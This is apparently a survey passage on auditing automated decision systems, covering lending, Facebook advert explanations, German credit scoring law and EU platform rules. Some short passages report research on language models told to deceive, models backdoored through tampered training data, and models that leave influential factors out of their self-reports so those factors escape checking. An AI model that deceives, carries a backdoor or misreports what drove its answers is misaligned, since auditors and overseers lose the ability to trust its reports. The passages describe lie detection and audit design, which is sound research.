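In East, between 16 and 20 of the 20 approved applicants are renters, because only four non-renters live there. In West, between zero and four are. The lender therefore approved between 16 and 24 of the 40 renters, and the remaining 46 to 54 approvals went to the 60 non-renters. The approval rate for non-renters is between 17 and 50 percentage points higher than the rate for renters. The auditor has shown that a gap exists but cannot identify any individual approved renter.

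A more common approach would give a single figure of about 28 points. It requires the auditor to assume that renters and non-renters in the same neighbourhood had the same chance of approval, which rules out in advance part of the unequal treatment the audit is meant to detect. Kallus and colleagues consider such an assumption unrealistic in most cases.

They tested their bounds on 14,903 American mortgage applications. Mortgage lenders record race, so the true gaps were known. Using county, income or both to predict race, they calculated ranges that all contained the true gap, but the ranges were wide and none ruled out a gap of zero. Sampling error accounted for little of the width, so more applications would hardly have narrowed the ranges. Surnames might have done so, but the data did not include them. In a second study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race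 so well that the ranges were narrow.

New York City's rules for auditing hiring software forbid auditors to use inferred race or sex. Cen and Alur point out that applicants who did not report these details then drop out of the analysis, so even a large set of records may contain too few usable ones. In that case the rules allow made-up test data, but they do not specify how to create it, so the data may again represent the wrong population.

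### Access, queries and computing power compared

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from access to a model's internals, compared with making more queries or using more computing power. For each of three tasks, they trained neural networks to act as the auditor and varied the networks' size, number of queries and level of access to the model. At the lowest level, the auditor received only the model's answer. The next levels added the numerical scores behind the answer, then the model's hidden layers, which hold its intermediate calculations.

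| Task | Systems audited | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Queries and computing power |
| Detect an answer that belongs to a different case | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per classifier | Access |
| Detect a language model's lie | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to one hidden layer |

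A larger auditing network reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 2 to 10 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points, as long as the network was large enough to use them. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the answers contain the information the auditor needs.

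The benefit of computing power may not carry over to a real audit. The auditing networks were trained on 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps the researchers knew. Someone auditing a single lender has no such collection to train a network on, and comparing two approval rates takes almost no computing.

In the second task, a dishonest provider answered some queries with the model's answer to a similar case with the opposite decision. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by how often it rated a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. An auditor that saw only decisions scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. On average, seeing the model's raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per classifier, more data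 made little difference.

The third task used existing conversations in which language models had judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The models were versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 conversations but no hidden layers, the auditor scored 0.90. With one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 with 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000.

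These lie detectors did much worse on unfamiliar lies. With all the data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds, such as falsely denying knowledge of an answer. More data or access sometimes worsened the results on unfamiliar lies, perhaps because the auditor had become too specialised.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate over these resources. A company that wants to keep its model's internals private might offer more queries instead. That could be a reasonable trade for an audit of group gaps, but it would not help an auditor catch the kind of false answers in the second task.

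The study does not show how well an audit works when some inputs are unknown. Each small classifier had five inputs, and the auditor knew all of them. The queries for estimating the gap also came from the same population used to measure the true gap. The auditor therefore did not face the problem that *P2NIA* describes, and a real auditor with the same number of queries could do much worse.

### The dispute over whether black-box access is enough

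Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for several reasons. The auditor cannot test every possible input, so the results depend on which ones the auditor chooses. The auditor also cannot examine the system's components separately, gets unreliable explanations of the system's decisions, and learns little about how to fix the system. A system may also pass simple tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased.

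*Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post by Cathy O'Neil on the blog mathbabe, answers each of these objections. O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, uses all the available historical data about how a system treated real people instead of inventing inputs. She thinks an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and the people who fix it should find out where. An auditor who was also paid to make repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only fixable ones. She does not mind how a system reasons if it consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination.

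Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum for an audit because it tests the actual system, whereas models built with the same training data or training method can behave differently. They accept that some audits need more access, but they see no clear need for it under New York's hiring law if the auditor has a suitable set of test cases, because that law is about rates.

The three disagree less than they seem to, because they are partly discussing different claims. Even Casper and colleagues accept that black-box tests can show that a system has failed at least once. Access to the model's internals makes failures easier to find, because an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would make the output more harmful.

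Casper and colleagues are right that a limited number of queries cannot prove that a system never fails. O'Neil's historical records cannot prove it either, because they cover only people who have already applied. Access to the system's internals does not necessarily make proof possible, since Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to analyse large models thoroughly enough.

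On how often renters fare worse, O'Neil has the better argument, as do Cen and Alur. Records of real decisions include the effects of unknown inputs, and the auditor does not have to invent cases. But O'Neil gets these records from cooperating companies or through regulators who insist on them, and a researcher with only the lender's web page cannot do the same. Casper and colleagues put background information, such as a system's data and details of its use, in a separate category called "outside-the-box" access. O'Neil's records come close to this category, so O'Neil's "black-box" audits may rely on some of the extra access that Casper and colleagues want.

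Even good records cannot support every claim about fairness. A system could pass a full set of tests on large groups and still treat one of 1,024 subgroups badly. Cen and Alur go too far when they write that black-box audit results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. That is true only if the provider uses the same system to answer auditors and customers. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the decisions alone did not reveal false answers.

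An auditor may also need to find the cause, depending on the accusation. Kallus and colleagues describe two main theories of discrimination in American law. Disparate impact means that a policy harms one group more than another, even if it looks neutral, so the rates O'Neil measures are central evidence. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone differently because of their group. To prove that, an auditor would need a controlled comparison and evidence from inside the company, such as documents explaining the developers' design choices.

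## Incomplete feature lists and explanations

An auditor could ask the lender what caused a decision. The lender might publish a list of features or give each refused applicant a reason, as some laws require. A complete and true answer would spare the auditor much of the guessing. But leaving out features, as the lender's list does, is only one way a disclosure can fall short.

| Shortfall | Example | Problem for the auditor |
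|---|---|---|
| Feature omitted | The list leaves out how long the applicant has held an account | The auditor does not know to ask about it or vary it |
| Description too broad | "Financial behaviour" covers missed payments, savings and card spending | Two applicants can match on the list but differ in the lender's data |
| No source | "Likely to move house" appears, but not the card spending behind it | The auditor does not know how to change the value |
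| No date | The list dates from some unknown time before the lender retrained its model | The auditor cannot tell which decisions it covers |
| One decision only | A letter blames a missed payment for one refusal | The auditor cannot tell whether the lender treats others the same way |

### Facebook's explanations of its adverts

Facebook has had all of these problems. Its "Why am I seeing this?" button gives users a reason for each advert, and its Ad Preferences Page shows them what Facebook has inferred about them. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, tested both tools by buying adverts and comparing the targeting they had requested with what Facebook told the people who saw them.

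The team recruited 35 volunteers, mainly colleagues and relatives, whose browsers recorded the adverts and explanations they received. It then ran 135 campaigns with neutral adverts for holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice. For most campaigns, it bid about three times the price Facebook suggested, to make sure the adverts reached the volunteers. Of the 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer.

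In 79 tests, Andreou and colleagues targeted ads at people who had two or three attributes at once, such as an interest in both video games and photography. Facebook never named more than one attribute. When the attributes were of the same type, it named the most common one in all 52 explanations the team collected. For example, it would mention video games (915 million interested users) and leave out photography (659 million). The rarer attribute narrows the audience more, so users got the less informative one. The team warns that an advertiser could hide a sensitive attribute by adding one that almost everyone has.

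Facebook's explanations also included targeting criteria that the advertiser had not chosen. In 65 tests the team chose no location, yet every explanation suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people living where the user was. The paper calls these explanations misleading rather than incorrect, because Facebook presented the location only as a possibility.

At the time, 45% of the 1,121 ready-made attributes that Facebook offered American advertisers came from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. The brokers' attributes included income and net worth. When the team targeted an attribute from the broker Acxiom, Facebook told the user that Acxiom had supplied the data but did not name the attribute. Brokers' attributes never appeared on the Ad Preferences Page either. A Facebook representative said the company left them out deliberately because it had not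 collected the data itself.

The page also gave only a vague reason for 97% of the interests it explained, such as that the user had liked a related Facebook page, without naming that page. About 11 attributes appeared or disappeared on an average day, and Facebook showed no history, so users could not look up which attributes it had assigned to them when they saw a particular advert.

The figure of 893 features that Le Merrer and Trédan cite for Facebook's adverts comes from this study. It is the number of attributes that Facebook showed one volunteer. It excludes the brokers' data and anything else missing from the page, so the true number was probably higher.

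Only 14 volunteers received the team's own adverts, which is too few to establish how Facebook chooses which attributes to mention. But one explanation that omits a targeted attribute is enough to prove that Facebook's explanations can be incomplete. The researchers could prove this only because they were the advertisers and knew which attributes they had targeted, whereas an ordinary user would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

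Even a complete explanation would have covered only the advertiser's choices. Who sees an advert also depends on competing bids and on how Facebook matches adverts to users, and the button gave no information about either factor.

### When software chooses the audience

That omission matters more now that advertisers can let Meta, Facebook's parent company, choose their audience. With Meta's Advantage+ tools, an advertiser no longer has to name any interests, and the software finds likely customers from their own past behaviour and that of similar users. For *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 adverts and their explanations from 201 Facebook users. Among adverts for local goods and services, 67% came with only generic reasons, such as the user being an adult in the United States.

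A gym could ask Meta to show its ad to any American adult and leave Meta's software to find people who live nearby. A generic explanation that the gym wanted to reach American adults would then accurately describe its request but omit how the software picked out this particular user. Castleman and Korolova could not see which advertisers had used Advantage+, so they inferred its role from the generic explanations.

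They also tested the "See less" button, which is supposed to reduce adverts on a chosen topic. They asked a random selection of participants to use it for parenting or body weight control. Among those who used it for parenting, the share of related adverts fell from 16.3% to 13.9%, while it rose from 13.0% to 19.1% among the others. For body weight control, the share rose in both groups, but less among people who used the button. Neither difference was statistically significant.

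The paper calls the button ineffective, but these results don't justify so strong a claim. Both differences were in the direction expected if the button worked. With only 74 people using the button and no more than 22 adverts from any participant, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the researchers reasonably suspect that blocking a named interest may do little if the software can now choose an audience without them.

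### Checking a single explanation

Suppose a lender refuses someone and gives a missed payment as the reason. The applicant can check that they missed a payment and that this is a plausible ground for refusal, but not whether the lender would refuse everyone else in the same position. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that one explanation can never establish that a provider did not use a forbidden feature, because the provider can always give a false reason that is plausible and fits the case.

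Explanations can still provide clues. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) examined language models that classify texts and explain their answers, after an attacker had tampered with their training data. The tampering often changed the answer without producing an explanation that fitted the text, so a poor fit was a useful warning sign. But the paper calls explanations "useful traces, not certificates" and leaves open how to establish that a stated reason caused a decision.

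Comparing several people's cases can expose a false reason. Suppose a lender refuses one applicant, citing a missed payment, but approves another who also missed one. The missed payment is then not enough for a refusal, which contradicts the lender only if it claimed the missed payment was sufficient. If the lender gave the missed payment as one reason among several, it could answer that the other applicant earned more.

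### Why an incoherent pair must exist

An incoherent pair leaves the lender no such answer, because the two cases match on every permitted feature:

permitted(x₁) = permitted(x₂), but f(x₁) ≠ f(x₂)

Here f is the decision system, and x₁ and x₂ are the two cases. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that if a system uses a forbidden feature, at least one incoherent pair exists. If a system has no incoherent pairs, any two applicants with the same permitted features get the same decision, whatever their forbidden features are. Changing a forbidden feature then never changes a decision, so the system does not use it.

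The auditor may have to search the whole feature space to find the pair. Suppose one of the lender's 20 features is the applicant's sex, which the law forbids the lender to use. The other 19 features have 524,288 combinations, and the auditor can compare a man with a woman for each one. If the lender treats them differently in only one combination, the auditor may have to test all 1,048,576 cases to find it.

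Applicants could also pool their experiences. The journal version of the paper, Le Merrer (2020), points out that covering N possible cases this way would take around N × ln N applicants, because many would repeat cases already covered. For the lender, that is about 15 million people, even if every combination were equally common. Applicants would also have to share sensitive details, such as their savings and employment.

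### The German Credit test

In practice, pairs may be much easier to find. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data to rate bank clients as good or bad risks, using all 24 features. They treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and status, age, and whether the client was a foreigner.

For each network, they set aside 50 clients and gave each one the four forbidden features of each of the other 49 in turn, which made 2,450 altered profiles. Swapping all four features changed the network's decision in 4.25% of cases on average, and each changed decision reveals an incoherent pair.

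If every pair independently has a 4.25% chance of being incoherent, the chance of finding none among n pairs is 0.9575^n. That drops to 1% after about 106 pairs. The paper, however, gives 160 pairs for 99% confidence, and the journal version repeats the figure. The other published figures are also too high:

| Feature swapped | Decisions changed | Published, for 99% | Recalculated, for 99% | Recalculated, for 99.9% |
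|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 246 | 368 |
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 | 490 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 107 | 160 |

The published numbers fit a confidence level of 99.9%, except that the figures for employment and age are swapped. The mistake does not affect the proofs, but it makes the test look about 50% more demanding than it is.

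The rate also varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points. A network one standard deviation below the average would change only 1.12% of its decisions, and an auditor would need 409 pairs to have a 99% chance of catching it.

Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated user would struggle to find a pair. 107 pairs would be a modest number for a regulator. But the auditor in the experiment could set all 24 features and knew which four were forbidden, both of which are large advantages. Le Merrer also accepts that a better search strategy might find pairs sooner.

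Severe discrimination is easier to detect. Suppose that among applicants with the same permitted features, the lender approves 70% of men and 62% of women, and never refuses a man when it would approve the matching woman. Then 8% of the matched pairs are incoherent, the same as the gap in approval rates between these men and women. An auditor who tested 56 pairs would have a 99% chance of finding at least one incoherent pair.

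### What a pair proves when the list is incomplete

These results divide all features into permitted and forbidden ones, so two cases that match on every permitted feature can differ only in forbidden ones. An auditor who has only the lender's list of 12 features cannot conclude that two cases matching on all 12 differ in a forbidden feature, because the eight unknown inputs may all be permitted.

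Suppose two applicants match on all 12 disclosed features, but the lender approves one and refuses the other. Its decision can be written as

f(d, h, r, t)

where d is the disclosed features, h the undisclosed ones, r any element of chance, and t the state of the system at the time, including anything it has stored from earlier queries. The two applicants have the same d. If h, r and t were also the same, or made no difference, the decisions would match. Either the list is incomplete, then, or the system involves chance, or it changed between the two decisions.

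A feature list can be incomplete even if it names every feature. If it gives income in broad bands but the software uses the exact amount, two people in the same band can get different decisions. Chance may explain the differences in egg prices on Instacart, since the company said it had assigned shoppers to price groups at random.

The auditor can narrow the explanations by having both people apply again from their own accounts, five times each in random order. If the lender approves one person every time and refuses the other every time, chance and changes to the system become poor explanations. If the two accounts were interchangeable, a complete split in that direction would have a probability of 1/252. The lender might have randomly assigned each account to a lasting test group, but that group would then be an input missing from the list.

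This still does not prove discrimination, because the missing feature may be a two-year account history, which the lender might be free to use. To prove it, the auditor would have to either identify the feature and show that the law forbids its use, or show that the rule harms a protected group without good reason.

Failing to find a pair proves even less. If new test accounts all have the same default values for the undisclosed features, an auditor could compare thousands of them without finding a pair, even if the lender relied heavily on those features.

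### Detecting a missing feature in past records

An auditor may be able to detect a missing feature without submitting any queries. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, propose a test for auditors who have records of past cases, the score the provider gave in each case, and what happened afterwards. For the lender, that would mean knowing who repaid their loans. The auditor then takes three steps:

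1. Train one model to predict the provider's scores from the known features.
2. Train another model to predict the real outcomes from the same features.
3. Check whether the two models tend to make large errors on the same people.

Suppose people with a long account history repay more often, and the lender gives them better scores for it. If the records leave out account history, neither model can use it. Both will then tend to be wrong about the same applicants, so their errors will be correlated.

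Tan and colleagues found such a correlation for COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend. They used data that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from a Florida county through a public records request. The correlation was weak but clearly above zero, between 0.10 and 0.13. The correlations were close to zero for three other scores, which were used or proposed for rating loans, finding weapons in New York police stops and predicting involvement in Chicago shootings.

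Other evidence suggests that the COMPAS data lacked important features. None of the models reproduced the scores well, and they typically missed by about two points on a scale of 1 to 10. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage of training examples was probably not the main problem.

The test detects a missing feature only if that feature helps to predict the real outcome. If the lender marked people down for something unrelated to repayment, the model of the scores would make errors but the model of the outcomes would not, so the test could miss the most arbitrary kind of discrimination. The two models' errors might also be correlated because both models handle some unusual group badly. Even when a feature is missing, the correlation does not show which one.

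The same approach can help check a disclosed list. Chicago's police had published 16 features and said their score used eight of them. Tan and colleagues trained a model on all 16 to imitate the score. Their model relied on the eight the police had named and gave almost no weight to the others, which included race and sex. This supports the police's statement about the inputs, but the score could still disadvantage a racial group through features correlated with race.

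### How truthful explanations save queries

A provider's explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, if the auditor has good reason to trust them. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) examines how many queries it takes to find out whether a particular feature ever affects a decision. The number depends on the type of model and the type of explanation.

Counterfactual explanations of linear models reduce the work of an audit the most. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. A counterfactual explanation gives the applicant the most similar case that would have received the opposite decision.

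Suppose the lender uses a linear model and tells a refused applicant that the nearest approved application has an income four units higher, debts two units lower and the same number of years at the current address. The auditor can work out the relative weights of these features from this single query. The boundary between approval and refusal in a linear model is flat, so the shortest path to it meets it at a right angle, and the direction of that path is proportional to the weights. Income therefore counts twice as much as debt, in the opposite direction, and years at the address have no effect on any applicant.

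A decision tree classifies a case through a series of questions, and the explanation can be the questions that led to the decision. The auditor changes one answer, sees which questions follow, and continues until the feature they are looking for appears. For a tree trained on census data to predict income, this took 11 queries on average, compared with 248 for random testing. For a larger tree trained on credit card defaults, it took 54 instead of 905.

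Other truthful explanations may not help the auditor at all. For example, an "anchor" describes a range of similar cases that nearly all get the same decision, and a provider could truthfully choose anchors that add nothing to what the auditor already knows. Typical anchors were more useful, though. On the census data, they more than halved the number of queries needed to learn a linear model accurately.

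These reductions apply only to features that the explanations cover. If the lender's counterfactuals mentioned only the 12 disclosed features, the auditor could learn the relative weights of those 12 but nothing about the other eight.

They also disappear if the auditor has to check each explanation. An auditor can easily submit a counterfactual to see whether it gets the opposite decision, but verifying that no closer case does may be very hard. For anchors, Yadav and colleagues show that checking a claim to within one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 cases, while random testing for a feature that changes 1% of decisions takes only a few hundred. If the provider is likely to lie, the auditor does better to ignore the anchors. If the provider answers all the auditor's queries with a different model from the one it uses for real decisions, the auditor cannot detect this from queries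 alone.

### The cost of checking explanations

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much data an auditor needs to check explanations that apply to a limited range of cases. Each explanation consists of a region around an applicant's case and a simple rule that is supposed to hold there. For example, a lender might say that it refuses nearly everyone who rents and has missed a payment. The auditor sees the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people, but cannot choose the cases.

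To check the rule, the auditor needs to see other people in the same region. If the region covers 10% of applicants, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 100 of them. If it covers one applicant in a million, the sample will probably contain nobody else, and the lender could have made up the rule. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to

1/λ

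where λ is the share of cases covered by the smallest region. They also give a method that needs about this much data, so the size of the regions largely determines whether an audit is practical.

The region an explanation covers can shrink very quickly as the number of features grows. In one artificial example with d features, any explanation that uses a linear rule must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or cover at most 3^(1−d) of all cases. That maximum is one case in nine with three features and about one in 1.2 billion with 20.

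The two researchers conclude that groups of users can never audit such explanations in the typical high-dimensional setting, and that someone with more access to the model must do it. Their argument is convincing for a feed that depends on the last 128 posts a user engaged with, since hardly any two users will have similar histories. The problem is smaller for a lender that gives broad reasons based on a few features, and the researchers accept that such explanations can remain auditable. Even then, a rule that correctly predicts the decisions in the region it covers may mislead people about why the lender made them.

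An auditor who can check only some of a provider's statements also has to decide which ones to check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines this choice for language models that report which factors influenced their answers. If the auditor checks only the reported factors, a model can keep a factor from being checked by omitting it. The paper finds that reserving a small share of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the report can remove the incentive to omit factors, without increasing the total number of checks. The five models tested did not reliably infer these incentives on their own, but they did respond to them once the researchers explained them.

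The lender's auditor could do the same by using ten of every hundred checks to test unlisted features, such as phone contracts or the age of the account. The auditor would still have to think of the right features and find a way to vary or observe them, which is difficult without the power to demand the lender's records.

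## What the law makes providers disclose

Several laws give someone the power to compel disclosure, but rarely an outside auditor who has access only to a web page. A refused applicant can often demand an explanation of that one decision, and a regulator may be able to demand data or source code. None of the main EU and US laws on automated decisions gives members of the public a general right to a complete list of the features a system uses.

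### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If the organisation makes an important decision about them by automated means alone, Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only the person concerned can ask, so an auditor needs volunteers who request their own information and pass it on.

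In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on how much a provider must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as too weak. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a provider must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm does not meet this standard. The court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations that save an auditor many queries.

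If the online lender from the earlier examples decided by software alone, a refused renter could find out that account history had counted against them, even though the lender's public list omits it. The GDPR is therefore one of the few ways an outsider can learn about an unknown input.

If the lender objected that the information is a trade secret, it would have to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests and decide how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that deny access as a rule when a trade secret is at stake. An auditor may still see less than the authority or court did.

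In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would let organisations refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A provider could try to use such a rule against auditors who pool volunteers' requests.

### SCHUFA's old scores

SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, shows how much these rights can change in practice. The company says it holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) by the consumer federation vzbv. Banks, phone companies and online shops use its scores to decide which customers to accept.

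In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA had to tell people which data it held about them but could keep its scoring formula secret. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the score drew on about 100 criteria. For its older industry scores, SCHUFA describes only broad types of data, such as previous payment defaults, whose number, type and duration "can be included in the score". Someone who read this would not know whether a default had lowered their score, or by how much.

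The arrangement also let each company say the other was responsible, because the bank had refused the loan without knowing how SCHUFA calculated the score. The CJEU largely fixed this problem in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party relies heavily on it.

### The October 2026 ruling

How much SCHUFA then had to explain remained in dispute until the Federal Court of Justice ruled on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a man who had received a table of every score SCHUFA had sent to its customers over the previous 12 months. His estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries from the same bank, and the letter containing the table gave no reason for the differences.

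The court held that such a letter was not enough if the scores had led to an automated decision. SCHUFA would have to explain how it arrived at its rating for each type of data, how it weighted the types against one another, and why the scores differed so much. It would not have to reveal a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. The court rejected a blanket objection based on trade secrets.

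SCHUFA nevertheless formally won the appeal. The lower court had considered it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed the man. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed and sent the case back for a new hearing.

A consumer must therefore prove that a company relied heavily on the score, which is hard from outside. The court created a presumption to make this easier. The consumer has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one connected to it, made an unfavourable decision about a contract around the same time. SCHUFA must then provide grounds to doubt that the score was decisive. Pfitzer notes that several regional courts had demanded more from consumers.

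The presumption is a legal shortcut, so an auditor cannot treat it as a finding that the score caused the decision. For example, a bank might receive an applicant's score and refuse them a loan the next day because their income is too low. The timing entitles the applicant to an explanation, but it does not show that a better score would have got them the loan.

The ruling concerns the old scores and the law as it stood before November 2026. taz's *Schufa muss transparenter werden* (2026) reports that SCHUFA intends to replace those scores completely by the end of 2028, so some people may need the ruling for another two years.

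### Germany's new scoring law

A new provision, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. The text appears in a committee report, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). On request, a company that produces a score must tell the person:

- which of their data and which criteria it used
- how it weighted the categories and the individual criteria that influenced the score most
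- how informative the score is
- which scores it produced and who received them.

The company must keep this information for a year, so people can ask about a past refusal as well as their current score. The section has no trade-secret exception of its own.

Section 37a explicitly requires disclosure of how informative a score is. The Federal Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people no right to this information. But the court also found the phrases "most strongly" and "informative value" too vague for an order against SCHUFA, and the new law uses both. Courts will probably have to decide what they require.

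Section 37a also bans certain inputs, including a person's age, sex, name and address data, payments into and out of their bank accounts, and personal data from their use of social networks. This gives auditors a specific rule to test instead of a general complaint about unfairness, and a single use of a banned input would break it.

In the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), Germany's data protection authorities take the position that § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) applies directly only to automated decisions. It does not apply directly if a bank employee really weighs each case and treats the score as one factor among several. The authorities still want companies to consider the section's bans when they assess whether other scoring is lawful.

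### What an outsider can now check

SCHUFA changed its main score before the law took effect. The new score dates from 17 March 2026, according to PwC Legal. It runs from 100 to 999 points and combines twelve criteria, each with its own points. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score and promises that consumers and companies see the same number.

The company publishes the points for each criterion. For the age of a person's oldest bank contract, which can be a credit card, a loan or a current account with an overdraft, SCHUFA gives these values:

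| Oldest bank contract | Points |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Less than three months old | 0 |
| Three months | 3 |
| One year | 12 |
| Four years | 23 |
| Ten years | 49 |
| Twenty years or more | 69 |

An auditor can see from this table, without submitting a query, that someone who opens their first such account drops from 18 points to zero on this criterion and still has only 12 a year later. The rule is therefore not monotone if having a bank contract counts as an improvement.

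The table also shows how a permitted feature can act as a proxy for a forbidden one. A person who got their first overdraft on their 18th birthday has 23 points at age 22 and cannot reach 69 points until age 38. The new law bans the use of age but does not mention the age of a contract. In one of the complaints that vzbv collected, a 22-year-old objected to this kind of disadvantage.

Comparing criteria shows which ones matter most. SCHUFA gives 117 points to people with no enquiries or transactions for current accounts and credit cards in the past 12 months, and none to people with three or more, counting any within 28 days of one another as one. Three separate credit card applications in a year can therefore lose someone more points than 20 years of banking can earn them. For enquiries from outside banking, it gives 99 points for zero or one and no points for four or more.

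Because the points add up, a complete points table makes the number of possible combinations much less of a problem. If each of the twelve criteria had five levels, there would be 244,140,625 combinations but only 60 entries to read. An auditor could work out the score for every combination and prove that a given change in one criterion never lowers it. These conclusions would hold for the published rule, but they would hold for real scores only if SCHUFA's software followed that rule.

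Consumers can also add up their own points and compare the total with the score SCHUFA reports. If the two differ, either the published rule or the data used in the calculation is wrong for at least one person.

### What SCHUFA's customers still cannot see

Consumers who recalculate their score correctly may still not know why a bank refused them. The bank can combine the score with its own information and choose its own threshold, neither of which appears in SCHUFA's table.

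The bank may not have used that score. Hesse, citing reporting by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, writes that SCHUFA has other models alongside the transparent one, including a separate score for mortgages. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can also get additional credit data on request, and that SCHUFA rejects the criticism that it lacks transparency. The new score is much more open than the old ones, but "completely transparent" doesn't describe the other scores and data a lender can buy.

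The points do not show where the underlying data came from, either. Between March and May 2026, consumer advice centres recorded complaints from people whose scores fell when the system changed, even though their finances had stayed the same. One person disputed SCHUFA's record of how long they had lived at their address. SCHUFA offered to correct it only if they paid for an official certificate, and did not tell them where its information came from. vzbv selected striking cases, so its report cannot show how common such problems are.

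That complaint also raises the question of whether the new law's ban on address data covers how long someone has lived at an address. The law's wording is unclear on this point, and the twelve criteria date from before the ban.

An outsider also cannot calculate how the score affects different groups. The table gives the points for a long banking history, but not how many men, women or recent immigrants have one. Each person has a right to see their own file, but that right does not give an auditor the representative sample needed to measure differences between groups.

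### Platforms and researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act provides access to data on many users at once, but only from online platforms and search engines, so it would not help anyone auditing a small online lender.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria and explain their relative importance. The duty has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, with an exemption for small companies. Anyone can read the disclosure, but it only summarizes the parameters. If a feed takes in the user's history directly, the platform could truthfully name "your past activity" as the main parameter and reveal very little.

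Article 40 gives researchers more. It covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and provides two kinds of access:

1. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests, including some at non-profit organisations, can get data that is already publicly accessible on the service, such as public posts.
2. Researchers at research organisations can apply to a national regulator for internal data. They must be studying systemic risks in the EU, such as effects on elections or children, or measures against those risks.

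The second route opened in practice on 29 October 2025, when a delegated act with the detailed procedure came into force. The act's examples of data researchers might request include data used to personalise recommendations and the results of platforms' own experiments. An auditor with this data could study what real users saw, and what caused it, without relying on test accounts.

A platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend a data request on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the request. The regulator then decides whether to amend the request, so a platform cannot refuse it simply by invoking a trade secret.

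The Commission has enforced the rules on public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome for researchers. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms had prohibited eligible researchers from collecting such data independently, for example by scraping.

Regulators can demand explanations of how a recommender works, and the European Commission can order access to a very large platform's databases and algorithms. In January 2025 the Commission told X to hand over internal documents about its recommender and recent changes to it. Officials must protect trade secrets, so outside auditors may learn only the conclusions.

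### The AI Act's delayed promise

For lending, the EU's AI Act may be more useful, because it classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It exempts software for detecting financial fraud, so a lender's fraud check could fall outside the high-risk rules even if it caused a refusal.

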